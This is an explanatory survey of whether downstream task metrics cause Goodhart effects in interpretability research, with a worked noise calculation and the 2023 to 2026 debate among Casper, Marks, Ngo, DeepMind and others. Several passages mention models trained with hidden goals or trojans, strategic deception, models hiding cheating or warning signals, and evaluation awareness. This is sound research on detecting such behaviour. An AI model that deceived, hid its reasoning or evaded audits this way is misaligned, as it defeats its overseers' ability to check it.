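# Goodhart effects of downstream task metrics on interpretability research

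## Interpretability methods, their scores, and Goodhart's law

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots such as Gemini and ChatGPT. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the billions of numerical parameters that determine a network's behaviour, and nobody writes down the procedure the network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to find that procedure by studying the network's internal computations.

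Interpretability researchers have long had trouble telling whether they are making progress. Since 2023, a growning number have responded by testing their methods on downstream tasks, meaning tasks whose goal makes no reference to interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests or making a model more honest. A method passes if it beats a baseline, which is a simpler or standard way of doing the same job. The worry about this practice is Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure tends to stop tracking what people chose it to measure once it becomes a target. If the field rewards success on these tasks, researchers might get better at them without understanding networks any better.

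### The methods

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a system Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks before its chatbot answers them. These requests are hard to detect because they often resemble requests from engineers defending a network.

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, usually thousands, for each token. These lists are called activations, and each can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Much interpretability work rests on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in that space, so that the arrow for a malware request points further along some "harmful" direction than the arrow for a cake recipe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*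 (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers, finds good support for this hypothesis for some concepts, but also counterexamples to the claim that it holds for all of them.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. To build one, the DeepMind team took requests that carried the label "attack" or "harmless", ran them through the model, and saved the activations at a layer near the middle. The simplest probe then computes

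score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the activation vector of token j, and w is a list of weights that training adjusts until attacks score high and harmless requests score low. The system flags any request whose score exceeds a threshold. (The team's better probes replace the plain average, which dilutes a short harmful passage in a long document.) Probes cost little to run, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. They are also a plain case of supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples that carry the correct answers. Whoever wrote the labels decided what counts as an attack, and a good probe shows only that something in the activations goes along with that decision. The model itself may make no use of that something, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

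A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without labels. It is a second, two-layer network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ, with nearly all of the a's equal to zero.

Each unit of the dictionary is a latent, with a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength aᵢ that varies from token to token. The dictionary usually has far more entries than x has numbers. This reflects the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions as long as few of them are active at once. Researchers train the dictionary to keep the sum close to x while activating few latents, hoping that each latent will then stand for one concept. They guess which concept by reading the texts that activate the latent most strongly. In the cyberattack example, a researcher might find a latent that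 activates on requests for malware and use it as a detector without having labelled any attacks. Such a latent may not exist, though. According to the same review, more often than not no small set of latents matches the concept that somebody needs.

Probes and SAEs only read activations, but other methods change them. Steering, for example, adds or subtracts a vector from a model's activations while the model runs. The vector might be the probe's w or the direction of the malware latent. If adding it makes the chatbot refuse to give a cake recipe, and subtracting it makes the chatbot write malware, then the direction influences behaviour, which the probe's accuracy alone can't show.

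Ablation means replacing a component's activation with a neutral or unrelated value to see what changes. The replacement can come from another prompt. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, one runs a model on "the capital of France is", swaps in activations from "the capital of Italy is", and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. The swap identifies the components that distinguish France from Italy, but gives no information about the parts that both prompts share, such as whatever makes the model answer with a city.

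Ablation is the main tool for finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour. For example, a circuit for refusing cyberattack requests might include some components that respond to mentions of malware, others that respond to the form of a request, and a few later ones that push the reply towards an apology. To find a circuit, researchers choose a set of prompts, treat the network as a graph of components, replace the components' activations, and keep the components for which this changes the answer. They then guess what each remaining component does and test the guess with further experiments. This last stage depends a good deal on intuition, and published papers rarely include the guesses that failed.

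### Internal scores and task metrics

Researchers score all of these methods, and the scores are of two kinds. Internal scores rate the interpretation itself. For an SAE, the usual one is reconstruction error, the distance between the original activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them, at a given number of active latents. For a written explanation of a latent, such as "active on requests for malware", the simulation score measures how well someone, usually another language model, can predict the latent's activations from the explanation. The detection score is simpler and measures how well a judge who has only the explanation can pick out the texts that activate the latent. For a circuit, the standard score is faithfulness, or how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

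A task metric is a score on a downstream task. For the cyberattack detector, Kramár and colleagues use a weighted sum of the share of harmless requests that the system flags and the share of attacks that it misses, with more weight on false alarms. They choose the threshold that gives the lowest weighted error on one dataset and report the error on another.

An SAE may reconstruct activations very accurately without having a latent that is useful as a detector, and a probe may detect attacks very well without showing how the model handles them. A task metric can also fail to measure what the task is meant to achieve. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes separated broad collections of harmful and harmless requests well, but on one model, the threshold set on that data blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones.

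It would be better to measure understanding directly, but nobody knows how. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals with it. The definition is sensible, but both parts are hard to test. No finite set of prompts covers arbitrary inputs, and there is no answer key because nobody wrote the algorithm that the network learned. Researchers can make a key by compiling a known program into a small network, or by training a model to have a secret for colleagues to find, but a method that recovers a planted answer may still fail on a network where nobody planted one. Asking whether an explanation looks right doesn't help much either, because the texts that most activate a direction often suggest a plausible story even when the direction is arbitrary.

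Many of the practical goals are also out of reach because they concern systems that do not exist yet. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, calls such a goal a "North Star", for example catching a future model that schemes against its developers. It calls a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal a "proxy task". The essay's test for a proxy task is whether success on it would convince you that you had come closer to the goal. The team thinks reconstruction error fails this test, because zero error would be wonderful but is unrealistic, and nobody can say what a merely lower error implies about what an SAE can do. Sharkey and colleagues have a similar complaint about sparsity, which researchers adopted because sparser descriptions seemed easier to read, but which becomes unreliable as a guide when training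 optimizes for it hard enough. They allow that perhaps no proxy is sufficient.

So internal scores and task metrics are both stand-ins, and Goodhart's law is a hazard for both.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The phrase has since spread to schools, hospitals and machine learning, and its meaning has become vaguer. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four ways this happens, which often occur together.

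Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for luck. An imperfect proxy equals the goal plus some error, so whatever scores highest on the proxy probably also had a favourable error. If a team trains fifty SAEs and publishes the one with the best detection score, part of its lead comes from test texts that happened to suit it.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the proxy to values where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. A somewhat sparse SAE may be easier to read than a dense one, but under strong pressure for sparsity, a "harmful request" latent can stop firing on malware requests because a narrower "malware" latent fires instead. The "harmful request" label is then misleading. When a program trains against a proxy reward, the true reward commonly increases at first and then decreases, according to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement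 Learning* (2023).

Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the 2017 post in which Garrabrant first set out the four variants, gives the example of someone who wants to be taller, notices that tall people are good at basketball, and takes up basketball. An interpretability team does much the same if it adds ten thousand labelled attacks to a probe's training data and presents the lower error rate as a better understanding of the model.

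Adversarial Goodhart requires other people who know the metric and have their own aims. For example, a research group that needs to publish can report only the three tasks on which its method won, or compare the method with an untuned baseline. Garrabrant's post treats adversarial Goodhart as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. It treats regressional Goodhart as the most benign of the four variants and the hardest to avoid.

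The DeepMind team accepts that its own approach is vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Its essay gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

### How much a noisy score overstates

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate, and the result is milder than the word "collapse" suggests. Let U be the understanding that a method provides, on a scale where the average method has 0 and the variance across methods is 1. Let its score be S = U + noise, where the noise is independent of U, averages 0 and has variance v, and let both be normally distributed. For normal variables the best estimate of U from S is S multiplied by their covariance and divided by the variance of S. The covariance is 1 and the variance of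 S is 1 + v, so

E[U | S = s] = s / (1 + v).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a more general version of this formula and interprets it as optimization effort being split between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances. With v = 1, half of any lead on the score is a lead on the goal.

If researchers try 100 methods and adopt the one with the highest score, its expected score is 2.5076 × √(1 + v). Here √(1 + v) is the standard deviation of the scores, and 2.5076 is the expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, as tabulated in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Dividing the expected score by 1 + v gives the method's expected understanding.

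| Noise variance v | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 5.02 | 1.25 |

Choosing the method with the highest score still helps. A method picked at random has an expected understanding of 0, while the winner under even the noisiest metric in the table has an understanding of 1.25, better than roughly nine methods in ten. As long as this kind of noise is the only problem, the method with the higher score is always the better bet. But noisier metrics also produce higher winning scores, so someone comparing the winning scores of two subfields would favour the one with the noisier test.

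If a second metric has errors independent of the first, researchers can choose a method with one and estimate its quality with the other. With v = 1 in both, the winner that scored 3.55 should score about 1.77 on the fresh test, and the size of the drop shows how much of its lead was noise. Researchers can also average three metrics with independent errors and v = 3, which gives v = 1 and raises the winner's expected understanding from 1.25 to 1.77. Both remedies require independent errors. If every benchmark of harmful requests shares a quirk, such as the word "exploit" in all the harmful ones, averaging will not remove its effect.

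This arithmetic fails for causal Goodhart, because the score can rise with no gain in U. If v = 1 and a team raises its method's score by 2 through extra labels and tuning aimed at the benchmark, the formula would imply one more unit of understanding, but the true gain is zero. If every team does this equally, all scores rise, the ranking stays the same, and the field appears to have advanced. If some teams do it more than others, the boosts act like extra noise, so the noise in a metric depends partly on how hard people try to win on it. Boosts with variance 2 across methods raise v from 1 to 3, and the winner's understanding falls from 1.77 to 1.25 while its score rises.

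Garrabrant's post notes that causal Goodhart disappears when one only chooses among existing options. This matters for the dispute over task metrics because researchers can use a metric either to choose among methods built for other reasons or to decide what to build. The table covers only the first use, with a fixed pool of 100 methods. It leaves out the possibility that researchers stop proposing methods with high U and low S because those methods lose, which could lower the average U across the pool.

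That possibility is central to the claim that task metrics distort the research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric. Even *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the DeepMind essay, warns that the harder people optimize a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from its goal. On this view, researchers move towards supervised engineering, where labels and tuning reliably raise scores, and away from work whose value no current task would measure.

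Defenders of task metrics argue that research without them cannot be refuted. They say that researchers who check a plausible story about a latent or a circuit only with internal scores they designed themselves may never get a result that would make them give it up. If so, explanations that were never tested on a task should often turn out to be wrong when someone tests them. The critics' view instead implies that the methods that do best on tasks should add little to people's understanding of the network.

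## The arguments for and against task metrics, 2023 to 2026

### Casper's engineering standard

In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, published the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of twelve blog posts. He complained that the interpretability field had more than 5,000 papers in one database but had given engineers very few tools they wanted to use. He mostly blamed how researchers evaluated their own work.

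Casper distinguished three grades of evaluation, using a unit inside an image classifier as an example. In the first, evaluation by intuition, a researcher generates an image that strongly activates the unit, sees that it looks like dogs, and treats the hypothesis that the unit detects dogs as a conclusion. In the second, the researcher finds that the unit responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs. This is weak evidence, because a unit can correlate with dogs while doing something more complicated. In the third, the researcher gets good evidence by removing the unit and finding that the network can no longer recognise dogs, even in unusual photographs, but does as well as before on everything else. More generally, Casper wanted interpretations to help people predict how a network will handle unfamiliar inputs, edit the network, or replace it with something simpler that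 does the same job.

Casper's criticism of the lower grades was a Goodhart argument. When researchers judge explanations by whether they look convincing, the field selects for methods that explain mechanisms simple enough for people to grasp. It also selects for methods that work well in their best cases, because authors choose which examples to show. Scoring a method by the loss it was trained to minimise has a similar problem, unless that loss is exactly what the researcher cares about. Casper admitted that he had relied on proxies like these himself. To show how common this was, he checked every paper at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference with "interpretability" in its title, and found that none of the four tested its method in a way that would persuade an engineer. Four papers are too few to say much about a field, and one was a theoretical paper whose experiments involved no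 neural networks.

Casper also argued that interpretability tools are "entirely fungible" with other techniques for describing, evaluating and debugging models, and so should be held to the same standard. He told a parable about two researchers trying to fix a racially biased classifier, whose moral was that a difficult and interesting method deserves no preference over a simple one that works. He would therefore be content with the drift into supervised engineering that critics of task metrics fear, as long as the classifier stopped being biased.

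Casper and several coauthors also built the kind of test he was asking for. They planted twelve trojans, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave, in image classifiers. They then used nine methods to generate images meant to show what a network responds to, and people looked at these images and picked the trigger from a list of options. Because a trigger can be arbitrary and need not appear in any dataset, nobody could find it by going through the network's mistakes on ordinary test images. TABOR did poorly, as did three of the four versions of feature visualisation, a technique for drawing what a unit responds to. Even the better methods led people to the right answer less than half the time on average. People did best when they saw the output of all nine methods together.

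The trojan benchmark is a task metric, but a team could not win it by training a better classifier, because a person has to use the tool to learn something about the network. That makes it closer to a test of understanding than Casper's description of tools as interchangeable suggests. It is still easier than the real problem, because it gives people a list of options to choose from, which an engineer who suspects a trojan would not have.

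In an interview that year with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Casper gave three reasons for pushing the field this way: powerful AI might arrive soon, most interpretability work in AI safety was aimed at basic understanding and needed balancing, and applications give clearer signals of progress than exploration. He conceded that engineers benefit from exploratory work all the time, and said he wanted a mixture. He doubted basic science because, he said, people had been making much the same promises since about 2017 without any remarkable progress. This was his impression, not based on a count, and he admitted it was a very general claim.

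Some people who were more hopeful about mechanistic work also wanted applications. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, one participant hoped for projects that would work out why models refuse requests or hallucinate, and then use the answer to change that behaviour.

### The case against early numbers

*Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), by Olah and Jermyn of Anthropic, argues against relying on metrics while the field is so immature that researchers still disagree about whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of "features" at all. The paper argues that a single number works well for choosing between two well-defined hypotheses, as in a gravitational-wave experiment that tests general relativity against a rival theory, but poorly for finding out which hypotheses to consider. For example, a nineteenth-century physicist trying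 to explain the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear reactions however carefully he measured, because nobody had thought of them.

Olah and Jermyn also describe a pattern they call cargo-cult science, after Richard Feynman's name for research that copies the outward forms of science. Researchers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it very rigorously, with line plots and error bars. But the metric may not track the property, and measuring it more carefully does not show that it does. They admit that their own team fell into this in a study of SAEs, where promising summary statistics turned out to be misleading once people read the features. They think numbers are popular partly because line plots need them, and partly because a paper with standard plots is easy to defend.

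Olah and Jermyn propose relying on the "signal of structure" instead of statistical significance. They argue that researchers should trust a pattern that is too complex to be noise and that cannot have come from the measuring instrument or any other outside source. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells pass this test. A fault in a lens could not produce rows of neat compartments, and one such observation is enough to show that something is there, however many uninteresting specimens Hooke left out. They think the weights between curve-detecting units in an image network also pass.

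The condition about outside sources is hard to check, though. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They look highly structured, but much of the structure may come from the image itself. Olah and Jermyn themselves give this example, and say that qualitative researchers fool themselves very easily. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied a saliency method to a network with random, untrained weights and got maps that looked just as compelling.

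Olah and Jermyn's complaint applies fully to reconstruction error but less to the share of cyberattacks that a detector misses. That share has an obvious meaning and is a problem only when somebody treats it as a measure of understanding.

### Marks on winning as validation

Sam Marks, also at Anthropic, used the saliency maps to argue for task metrics in a March 2025 post. He worried that some interpretability insights are illusory, as with the saliency maps, which seem to work as simple edge detectors, and that others are true but unimportant. For example, he imagined someone discovering that, because of a rounding quirk, GPT-2's internal vector for "tough luck" is 1.00001 times longer than it should be, with no noticeable effect on the model's behavior.

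Marks proposed that researchers test an insight by solving a problem, even a toy one, that nobody can solve without it. An illusory insight should fail when people try to use it, and one that solves a problem is less likely to be trivial. Researchers can guard against known illusions with sanity checks such as the random network, but they tend to invent each check after a new kind of claim has appeared, whereas a task can expose an illusion that nobody foresaw.

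Beating a baseline is evidence of understanding only if the comparison is fair, so Marks insisted on using the best existing baseline, even if the researcher hasn't heard of it. He had learned this from his own work. After he and his colleagues presented a method called SHIFT as a success, he learned that a crude baseline, deleting certain words from the training data, was competitive with it. He said he would worry that SHIFT was "fancy token deletion" until somebody found a task where the deletion failed and SHIFT succeeded.

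He distinguished three kinds of test, which an example from his later writing illustrates. Suppose a hospital group wants a pneumonia classifier, but all its X-rays of sick patients come from hospital A and all its X-rays of healthy patients come from hospital B. Ordinary training produces a classifier that recognises the hospital instead of pneumonia.

- In a fair fight, every method gets the same X-rays and the same network, and nobody may collect more.
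- With no holds barred, a rival may do whatever works, such as obtaining X-rays of sick patients from hospital B.
- In the wild, the problem has to be one that people actually face, with all the options they would really have.

Marks asked only for fair fights. He thought these provide most of the validation value, and that conceptual arguments can partly settle which problems will matter later. But the rules of a fair fight create much of the gap that interpretability then fills, and whoever writes them usually has a method to promote. In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* (2025), Marks says openly that he starts with a collection of tools and looks for problems that suit them, the reverse of the usual order. Choosing problems this way invites the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, unless there are independent reasons to care about the restricted problem.

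In the same post he defines interpretability as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation, so a probe used only as a classifier doesn't count. He expects standard machine learning to win whenever a behaviour is easy to elicit and detect, which covers most work on building accurate classifiers, steering models with demonstrations, and resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Interpretability has a chance when something blocks the standard recipe of data plus feedback on behaviour. For example, a model may represent internally that its code cheats without disclosing this in its answers, or an aligned model and a deceptive one may behave identically on every input anybody can construct.

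Marks prefers tasks where useful labels are missing, which partly answers the worry that task metrics turn interpretability into supervised engineering. In his view, researchers who pick tasks with plentiful labels should expect either to be outperformed by ordinary methods or to start using them.

Marks also imagined the president of AT&T in 1955 asking Claude Shannon to justify information theory. In this scenario, Shannon's best answer is to point to problems that no one else can solve. A reader objected that the theory's elegance predicted its wide usefulness better than the problems it solved. Marks replied that many elegant mathematical structures have no use, so elegance is little evidence of usefulness before a theory's first application. He agreed that once a theory has several applications, its elegance can be better evidence of broad usefulness than one more application.

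### Ngo against "numbers-go-up" science

Five months later, Marks (2025) proposed something closer to a leaderboard in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. Alignment auditing means investigating a model for hidden goals or bad habits. Anthropic researchers had built AI agents that carry out audits, run them many times on a model with a planted goal, and varied the agents' tools. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data seemed to raise the success rate most. Marks suggested that an auditing researcher's job could be to build tools that raise this rate on a standard set of test models.

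He wanted interpretability to have a metric that researchers could optimize, as other branches of machine learning do. People who design network architectures, for example, try to lower the model's prediction error for a given training budget. That metric is imperfect, but in practice researchers don't spend their time finding ways to game it. Without such a metric, he thought, newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which research directions are working, and a few prominent people steer the field.

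Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, replied under Marks's post that numbers-go-up science is an oxymoron. He argued that great science comes from new concepts that people can't compare quantitatively with the old ones. He added that alignment is a problem because machine learning focuses on improving numbers instead of explaining artificial minds. Marks answered that the atomic physicists of 1945 showed their insights were real by causing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

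Ngo made a better argument in his second reply, which was that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to specify beforehand which problems it should solve. He argued that predicting which puzzles in biology Darwin's theory would settle was about as hard as coming up with the theory, and that physicists after Galileo would have had no idea which number to improve. He concluded that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray. He also thought the symptoms Marks listed were healthy. In his view, newcomers to a confusing field should be unsure what to work on, and the main skill they need is judging research without a score. He thought they could get plenty of feedback by testing predictions against reality.

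Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than no metrics, and said that he often complains to colleagues about badly chosen problems. He defended his position by saying that he had proposed one specific metric and that Ngo had not explained what was wrong with it. He also pointed out that Ngo's argument applies to any concrete problem that people set in advance, whether or not its outcome is a number. I think Marks is right about that, but it doesn't answer Ngo's argument, because a leaderboard is a very influential problem of this kind.

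Two other safety researchers criticised the metric itself. Fabien Roger thought the win rate mattered less than the test models. An auditing method tends to find a given planted problem almost always or almost never, so he saw much more value in a tool that works on a model where every other tool fails than in one that raises an agent's win rate from 50% to 60%. Ryan Greenblatt mainly worried that the test models would differ too much from the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so simply talking to them is very effective, but he did not expect that to hold for the systems that worry him most.

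Marks had conceded much of this in the post. In August 2025 the one metric he defended was still a plan, and it had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, which he estimated took 8 to 12 person-months to build. The team had to use that model both to develop its agents and to test them. Its builders also knew the answer, which made it easy to write prompts that nudged an agent towards it. Marks feared that the field might develop techniques that work only on planted problems, and suggested adding flaws that arose by accident, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

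### The DeepMind essay

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues (December 2025), made these arguments the policy of a large team. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and concluded that tests on tasks had taught it far more about their value than reconstruction scores had. Its priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, to go well, and it wants research to pay off within about ten years. The team thinks either of these beliefs is enough to justify much of its approach, and that even people who only want scientific understanding should check their insights on objective tasks.

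In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda distinguished two ways a task can protect researchers. An objective task protects them from believing false things, and choosing the task as a stand-in for a goal that matters protects them from spending years on things that are true but useless. These correspond to Marks's two fears, but Marks hoped that a win on a toy problem would help with both. The DeepMind team thinks a downstream task alone gives true insights that may not be important, so it adds the "North Star".

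The team's safeguards against Goodhart's law are mostly habits. It advises researchers to try simple methods first, keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, test on a different distribution of data, and change the task when it stops tracking the goal. A project that starts from curiosity needs no task at first, but after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, the researcher should look for a task that confirms the findings, and normally move on if there is none. The team uses the word "proxy" to remind researchers not to optimise the task blindly.

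The most important reply to critics is that a proxy task can test understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts any falsifiable prediction that follows from an explanation as a proxy task. If researchers claim that one direction in a model's activations controls refusal, they can predict that removing it will make the model comply with harmful requests, and then check. Another example is the auditing game, in which one group plants a hidden goal in a model and another group tries to find it. The paper describes this proxy as flawed. The searchers' dataset contained some obviously suspicious documents, so a good search engine could solve part of the puzzle.

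This answer weakens the charge that proxy tasks are narrow, but it also changes the team's demand. New methods must beat baselines, while explanations need only lead to non-trivial predictions that come true, such as the effect of an ablation. Few opponents of task metrics would object to the second requirement, and Ngo had asked for much the same thing. The Goodhart worry therefore applies mainly to comparisons between methods, where a supervised baseline can always be included.

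The DeepMind essay opens with work by Anthropic's interpretability team on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Yet Jack Lindsey, who led that work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. As *Balancing Rigor and Utility* notes, the DeepMind team granted that starting from proxy tasks might have led the Anthropic researchers nowhere. The DeepMind team attributed their success to unusually good taste and a neglected subject, and doubted that most readers could copy it.

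One commenter questioned whether tasks on ordinary present-day models are good proxies. Researchers can often extract a secret by writing the first words of a confession as the start of a model's reply and letting it continue, but this may work only because today's models aren't trained to expect it. The commenter suggested training a model to expect the trick and testing the methods on it, which might reverse their ranking. A member of the DeepMind team agreed that such models can test one narrow thing, but preferred real behaviour in real models wherever it exists.

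### Ngo, Bau and Gao reply

Ngo argued in response to the DeepMind essay that reasoning in terms of theories of change and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important science. He said Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. In the same comment he accused most of the AI safety field of Goodharting on the aim of writing persuasive memos for politicians. He called the DeepMind approach a step in that direction, though "significantly more principled" than his main targets.

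Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that Ngo was assuming a view of alignment that many people reject. Ngo replied by distinguishing engineering-type attempts to make models safer from science-type attempts, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and said he wanted more of the science-type work. Shah noted that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science. Ngo also argued that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the rise of deep learning put that aim on hold in favour of more legible metrics. He admitted that such explanations are easy to find after the fact.

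David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, replied to Nanda with the story of Galileo's telescope. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were making lenses for spectacles, a practical product. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into a better telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles out at sea, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, which had no such practical use, and saw moons circling Jupiter. Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, thinks that AI gives people their first chance to study a second kind of intelligence, and that they should study it even if there is no practical reason to.

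Bau's story about Galileo supports both sides more evenly than he intended. By the time Galileo looked at Jupiter, the telescope had already passed a downstream test, because anyone who doubted what it showed could wait for the ships it had spotted to arrive. A reader also objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been thinking about the dispute over whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the text. The story is still a good argument against stopping once the telescope worked on ships, and against choosing what to look at next by how much it would please the Venetian Senate.

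Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared full understanding to using a debugger instead of print statements, which give the programmer a few bits of information at a time. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and thinks people who know why an alignment technique works are more likely to notice when it will stop working.

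Unlike Ngo, Gao favors numerical metrics. He says that a healthy field needs good feedback and that ambitious interpretability already gets it from demanding internal scores. One test replaces a model's activations with activations simulated from the written explanations and checks whether the model still performs well. Another is a strict version of the faithfulness score for circuits. Every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions, and Gao thinks they should move to stronger ones as techniques improve. He expects people to find flaws in the metrics as they make progress and considers this normal.

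Gao and the DeepMind team disagree about which proxy to trust, so the dispute is not only about whether to use metrics. A metric on which every method scores zero can't yet rank methods, and weaker metrics are subject to Goodhart's law. Gao acknowledges that researchers have little incentive to publish a result that meets a stricter standard but looks no more impressive than the last one, and he proposes rewarding rigour to address this.

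One commenter questioned the goal of full understanding. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, the commenter argued, it seemed unattainable, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold. If it means good partial answers, the commenter saw no reason to call it ambitious. Another commenter defended the ambitious goal, arguing that pragmatic methods are limited because they find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which teaches models to hide the signal.

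### The replies of 2026

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, gives the fullest account of how task metrics might distort research. It describes two scoreboards, one for whether researchers learned something real about a model and one for whether a chosen metric improved. A field could keep both, but the post argues that in practice the second takes over because a higher number is easy to recognise and report. Interpretability research also takes extra work because it uses a model's internals, and it competes with methods that don't, so the research that survives is whatever beat the baseline.

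The post's main example is the natural language autoencoder, an Anthropic method from May 2026 in which a language model translates another model's activations into readable text. Its developers warn that the translation may describe things the activations don't contain, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text. The blogger concludes that the method could fail by both measures. But a task with a known answer is a good way to detect invented content, so the example supports task metrics at least as much as it counts against them. It also doesn't show that a metric drove anyone away from more mechanistic work, which would require evidence of which projects researchers dropped and why.

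In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Sohybe Amer asks the narrower question of how researchers would know that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal. He calls advice to keep questioning one's own proxies "more of a practice norm than a solution". Detecting the problem is hard because researchers can't compare a proxy with a goal that lies in the future. They can compare several proxies with each other, or wait for the next generation of models and see whether the old ranking of methods holds. Amer responds to Ngo's point about Newton by saying that Newton wasn't working under time pressure.

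Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), extend the demand for usefulness from AI safety to all of interpretability. They call work actionable if its insights guide decisions outside interpretability, and they grade it on concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how well they have tested it. The checklist in the paper asks researchers to beat standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, and to give explanations useful to their intended audience.

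The paper leaves room for work that scores low on both counts. Early studies of circuits recommended no action, but the paper calls such exploratory work imperative for the field. An exploratory finding about how some network layers store information later led to methods for editing facts in a model.

Orgad and colleagues describe nearly the opposite incentives from *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. They say that conferences accept interpretability papers for novel methods with no application, and that reviewers may dismiss applications as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer marked the paper as insufficiently actionable for 21.8% of submissions. Many authors who were trying to be practical therefore did not satisfy every reviewer. The figure is not evidence that task metrics are crowding out other research, though a workshop on this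 subject is a poor sample of the field, and large company teams may face different pressures from academics.

### What evidence could settle

Several claims in this dispute are predictions, and some results would count against them.

| Claim | Who relies on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that faced no outside test are often wrong | Casper, Marks | Most such explanations survive controlled tests |
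| Scores lose their meaning when researchers optimise them | Casper, Olah and Jermyn | Optimised scores keep agreeing with independent tests |
| Methods that win on tasks are mostly supervised learning | *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* | Methods that rely on understanding internals beat well-tuned baselines |
| Winning a task teaches researchers little about the model | *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* | Winning projects yield explanations that predict new behaviour |
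| Success on today's models carries over to later ones | *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* | Rankings of methods change with each generation |

Some other disagreements are about goals, and none of these results would settle them. Bau wants to know what thinking is, whether or not the answer is useful. The DeepMind team values understanding because it wants AGI to go well, and would drop a line of research that didn't help. Both could accept every row of the table and still fund different projects.

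Expected AGI timelines also matter. The DeepMind team thinks AGI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it particularly values work that would be useful by then. It also says that tight feedback would be worth having even if AGI were twenty years away. Gao's bet is easier to justify for someone who expects AGI in twenty years, but it looks bad to someone who expects it in three, even if it would eventually succeed.

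Ngo's claim that great discoveries resist planning is partly a prediction and partly a preference. His examples, Newton, Darwin and Einstein, are famous because their curiosity led to great discoveries. Nobody in the exchange counted the curious people who found nothing, or the planned projects that found something fundamental, so a young researcher can't judge from these examples how often either approach succeeds. The DeepMind team accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected work, and reports that its members disagree about how much of it to do.

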